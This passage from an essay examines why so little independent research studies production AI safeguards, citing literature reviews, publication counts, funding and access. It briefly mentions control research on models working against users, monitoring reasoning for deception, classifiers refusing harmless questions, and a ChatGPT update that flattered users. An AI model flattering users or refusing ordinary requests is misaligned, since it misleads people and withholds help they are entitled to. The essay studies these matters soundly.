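Safeguard work is closely similar, because in both cases the less glamorous work determines whether a system that does well in the laboratory will cope with ordinary use. This is only a parallel, though, since nobody in the study was talking about jailbreak classifiers. The study's method may be more useful than its findings. The researchers learned about a hidden part of AI development by interviewing the people who did it, without needing their data. Someone could interview the staff who tune classifiers and review flags in the same way, if their employers allowed them to speak, and ask how much credit the work earns.

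The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 100 people work full time on safeguards and lists five papers on the subject. Those figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the work goes unpublished. Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez co-wrote three of the five papers, including Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers. Much of the open literature on production safeguards may therefore depend on one group's willingness to publish.

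Few academics get round this by writing papers with company staff. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that academics and industry researchers write AI preprints together at roughly a third to half the rate expected if co-authors were paired at random. When companies do give outside researchers access, the terms often limit what those researchers can publish.

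Companies may also be publishing less in general. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, and cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, so secrecy cannot fully explain the decline.

Many safety researchers want to make a model that does not wish to cause harm, and see a filter as a patch on one that might. The *Shallow Review* describes the aim of safeguards as building "scalable and hardened things on top of an unsafe model". Strauss and colleagues trace the preference for alignment to a philosophy of existential risk that sees the model itself as the danger, but they do not test this interpretation.

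The same review contains evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Its overview page, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, counts six papers on safeguards, 16 on post-training alignment, 17 on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and 22 on control, which tries to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its users. Control and monitoring both put defences around a model instead of fixing the model itself. Researchers in this community therefore seem quite willing to study outer defences when the suspected attacker is the model, but they publish less about defences against its users.

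The work has less standing partly because of how the AI safety community defines its subject. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* excludes misuse and work close to products, though it describes such work as relevant. A researcher who reduced false alarms for pharmacology students might do valuable work that a guide to the field deliberately leaves out.

### Funders and fellowships

The preferences of safety funders are probably not the main reason for the work's low standing, because their grants account for rather little of the literature that conferences accept. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, is credited in 120 of roughly 2,300 papers, about 5%, and the next largest in ten. About 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations or funders on its list, and for 2026 the figure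 is 150 of 954. These are minimum figures, because the search could miss acknowledgements, but most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 of these papers, more than any other organisation. The published totals list organisations and topics separately, so they do not show whether MATS fellows avoid studying safeguards. Mentors tend to propose projects that a newcomer can finish in a few months, which would favour research on open models over research on private traffic, but that is a guess about incentives.

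Funding may also take years to have an effect. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions up to June 2026, finds that funding and research attention rarely move together, and one tends to follow the other by years. A grant programme for safeguards that began now might not increase the number of conference papers on them until late in the decade.

### Would access alone explain the pattern?

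Companies can see their own traffic, classifier scores and enforcement files, yet their published safety work is mostly about alignment and testing. Lack of access therefore can't be the only reason so little is published about production safeguards. Secrecy and commercial caution are the most likely other reasons.

Interpretability is a second test of whether lack of access explains how little is published. The weights of the leading commercial models are as private as their classifiers, yet interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts. Its researchers work on open models, which are reasonable stand-ins for private ones, and hope that the results carry over. Safeguards researchers have open models and open guard models too, so lack of access cannot explain why so few of them build and attack pipelines like FAR.AI's. It does explain why they lack a good substitute for real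 users, since WildChat is a poor stand-in for the people who use Claude at work.

Silva found that 4.8% of ethics papers use evidence from deployed systems, six times the share among safety papers, and that 4.9% use audits, compared with 0.4% of safety papers. Many companies are closed to both ethics and safety researchers, so research habits probably explain part of the difference. Ethics research grew out of studies of products already in use, such as face recognition and an algorithm that decided which patients got extra care.

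But the comparison is imperfect. Some systems that ethics researchers study are easier to reach, since an auditor can send photographs to a face recognition service without breaking a rule against jailbreaks. The two groups also publish in different places, with 97% of safety papers appearing at machine learning and language conferences. Even in ethics, about 95% of papers contain no evidence from a deployed system.

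Lack of access explains why outsiders have not measured precision on real traffic, missed misuse or mistaken bans. It is a much weaker explanation for the shortage of independent studies of false alarms, which need only an ordinary account. Opening the logs would help outsiders measure the first three. For more of them to study false alarms, researchers need a reason to think that the work will count towards a career.

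### Should outsiders leave safeguards to the developers?

Some safety researchers would regard the shortage of papers as a sensible division of labour, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their safeguards. A classifier that blocks harmless questions loses customers, one that uses too much computing power costs money, and one that fails can take a product off the market, as Fable 5's withdrawal showed. Within about a year Anthropic greatly reduced its classifiers' refusals and the computing power they used, and outsiders could not have done that tuning without its user traffic.

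The argument depends on what would happen without the outside researcher. Suppose an outsider could either improve a classifier in a way the company would discover six months later, or answer a question that no company would study for five years. If each result were worth the same amount for every year it arrived early, the second would be worth ten times as much. On this view, a talented researcher should work on a subject that companies neglect, perhaps a form of alignment with no immediate commercial use.

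Ziosi and colleagues partly share this view. They name the groups best placed to solve each of their open problems. For keeping guardrails matched to real risks as uses change, they list the developers' safety and deployment teams, businesses that build on the developers' models, and experts in safety engineering and risk management, but not AI researchers. For keeping monitoring accurate, they do include researchers who study human interaction with AI and ways to reduce its risks.

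The commercial argument is convincing for tuning classifiers, but weaker where a failure does not hurt the company. A company can measure the loss when customers leave over false alarms. But the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan may never have been a customer, and a student who gets one odd refusal will probably stay. Companies have less reason to look for such harms, and even less reason to publish what they find.

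Commercial pressure does not guarantee good monitoring, as OpenAI's own history shows. In 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the AI Disclosures Project, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, but the company gave more weight to positive results from user trials. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no evaluation tracking this behaviour after release. Lambert, the open-model researcher who criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, considers this an honest technical mistake with no commercial motive. On either account, OpenAI had commercial reasons to monitor its product and still did not track this behaviour. The case is only an analogy for safeguards, because the failure was in the model's behaviour and not in a misuse filter.

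The argument from incentives also depends on the developer having a large safeguards team. Many people use AI through products that other businesses build on a developer's model, and Strauss and colleagues note that these products may lack the protections of the developer's own app. They found little or no published research on how widely such businesses install guardrails or how well the guardrails work. A start-up with five engineers will not invent a new classifier, and it cannot see what Anthropic or OpenAI has learned internally. Independent research on cheap, well-tested defences would help it directly. So would a survey of what these products do, which needs no data from a frontier developer.

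The neglect may also be shrinking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes monitoring as a topic that grew from almost nothing after 2022. Its count is 53 papers up to 2026, compared with Silva's 18 up to 2025. The two counts use different rules, so the difference does not prove a jump in 2026, but it is consistent with growth. Official priorities are changing too. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, updated the previous year's list to reflect the growth of misuse and the spread of autonomous agents. However, much of the new monitoring research is about checking a model's reasoning for signs of deception, which may do little to help someone tell a curious student from a would-be poisoner.

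Research on attacks is already plentiful. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up about a quarter of the safety papers in both conference counts. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This work improves safeguards, and it shows that researchers will study live products when they have permission and a clear way to score success. But because there is so much of it, another jailbreak paper would probably add less than a study of false alarms.
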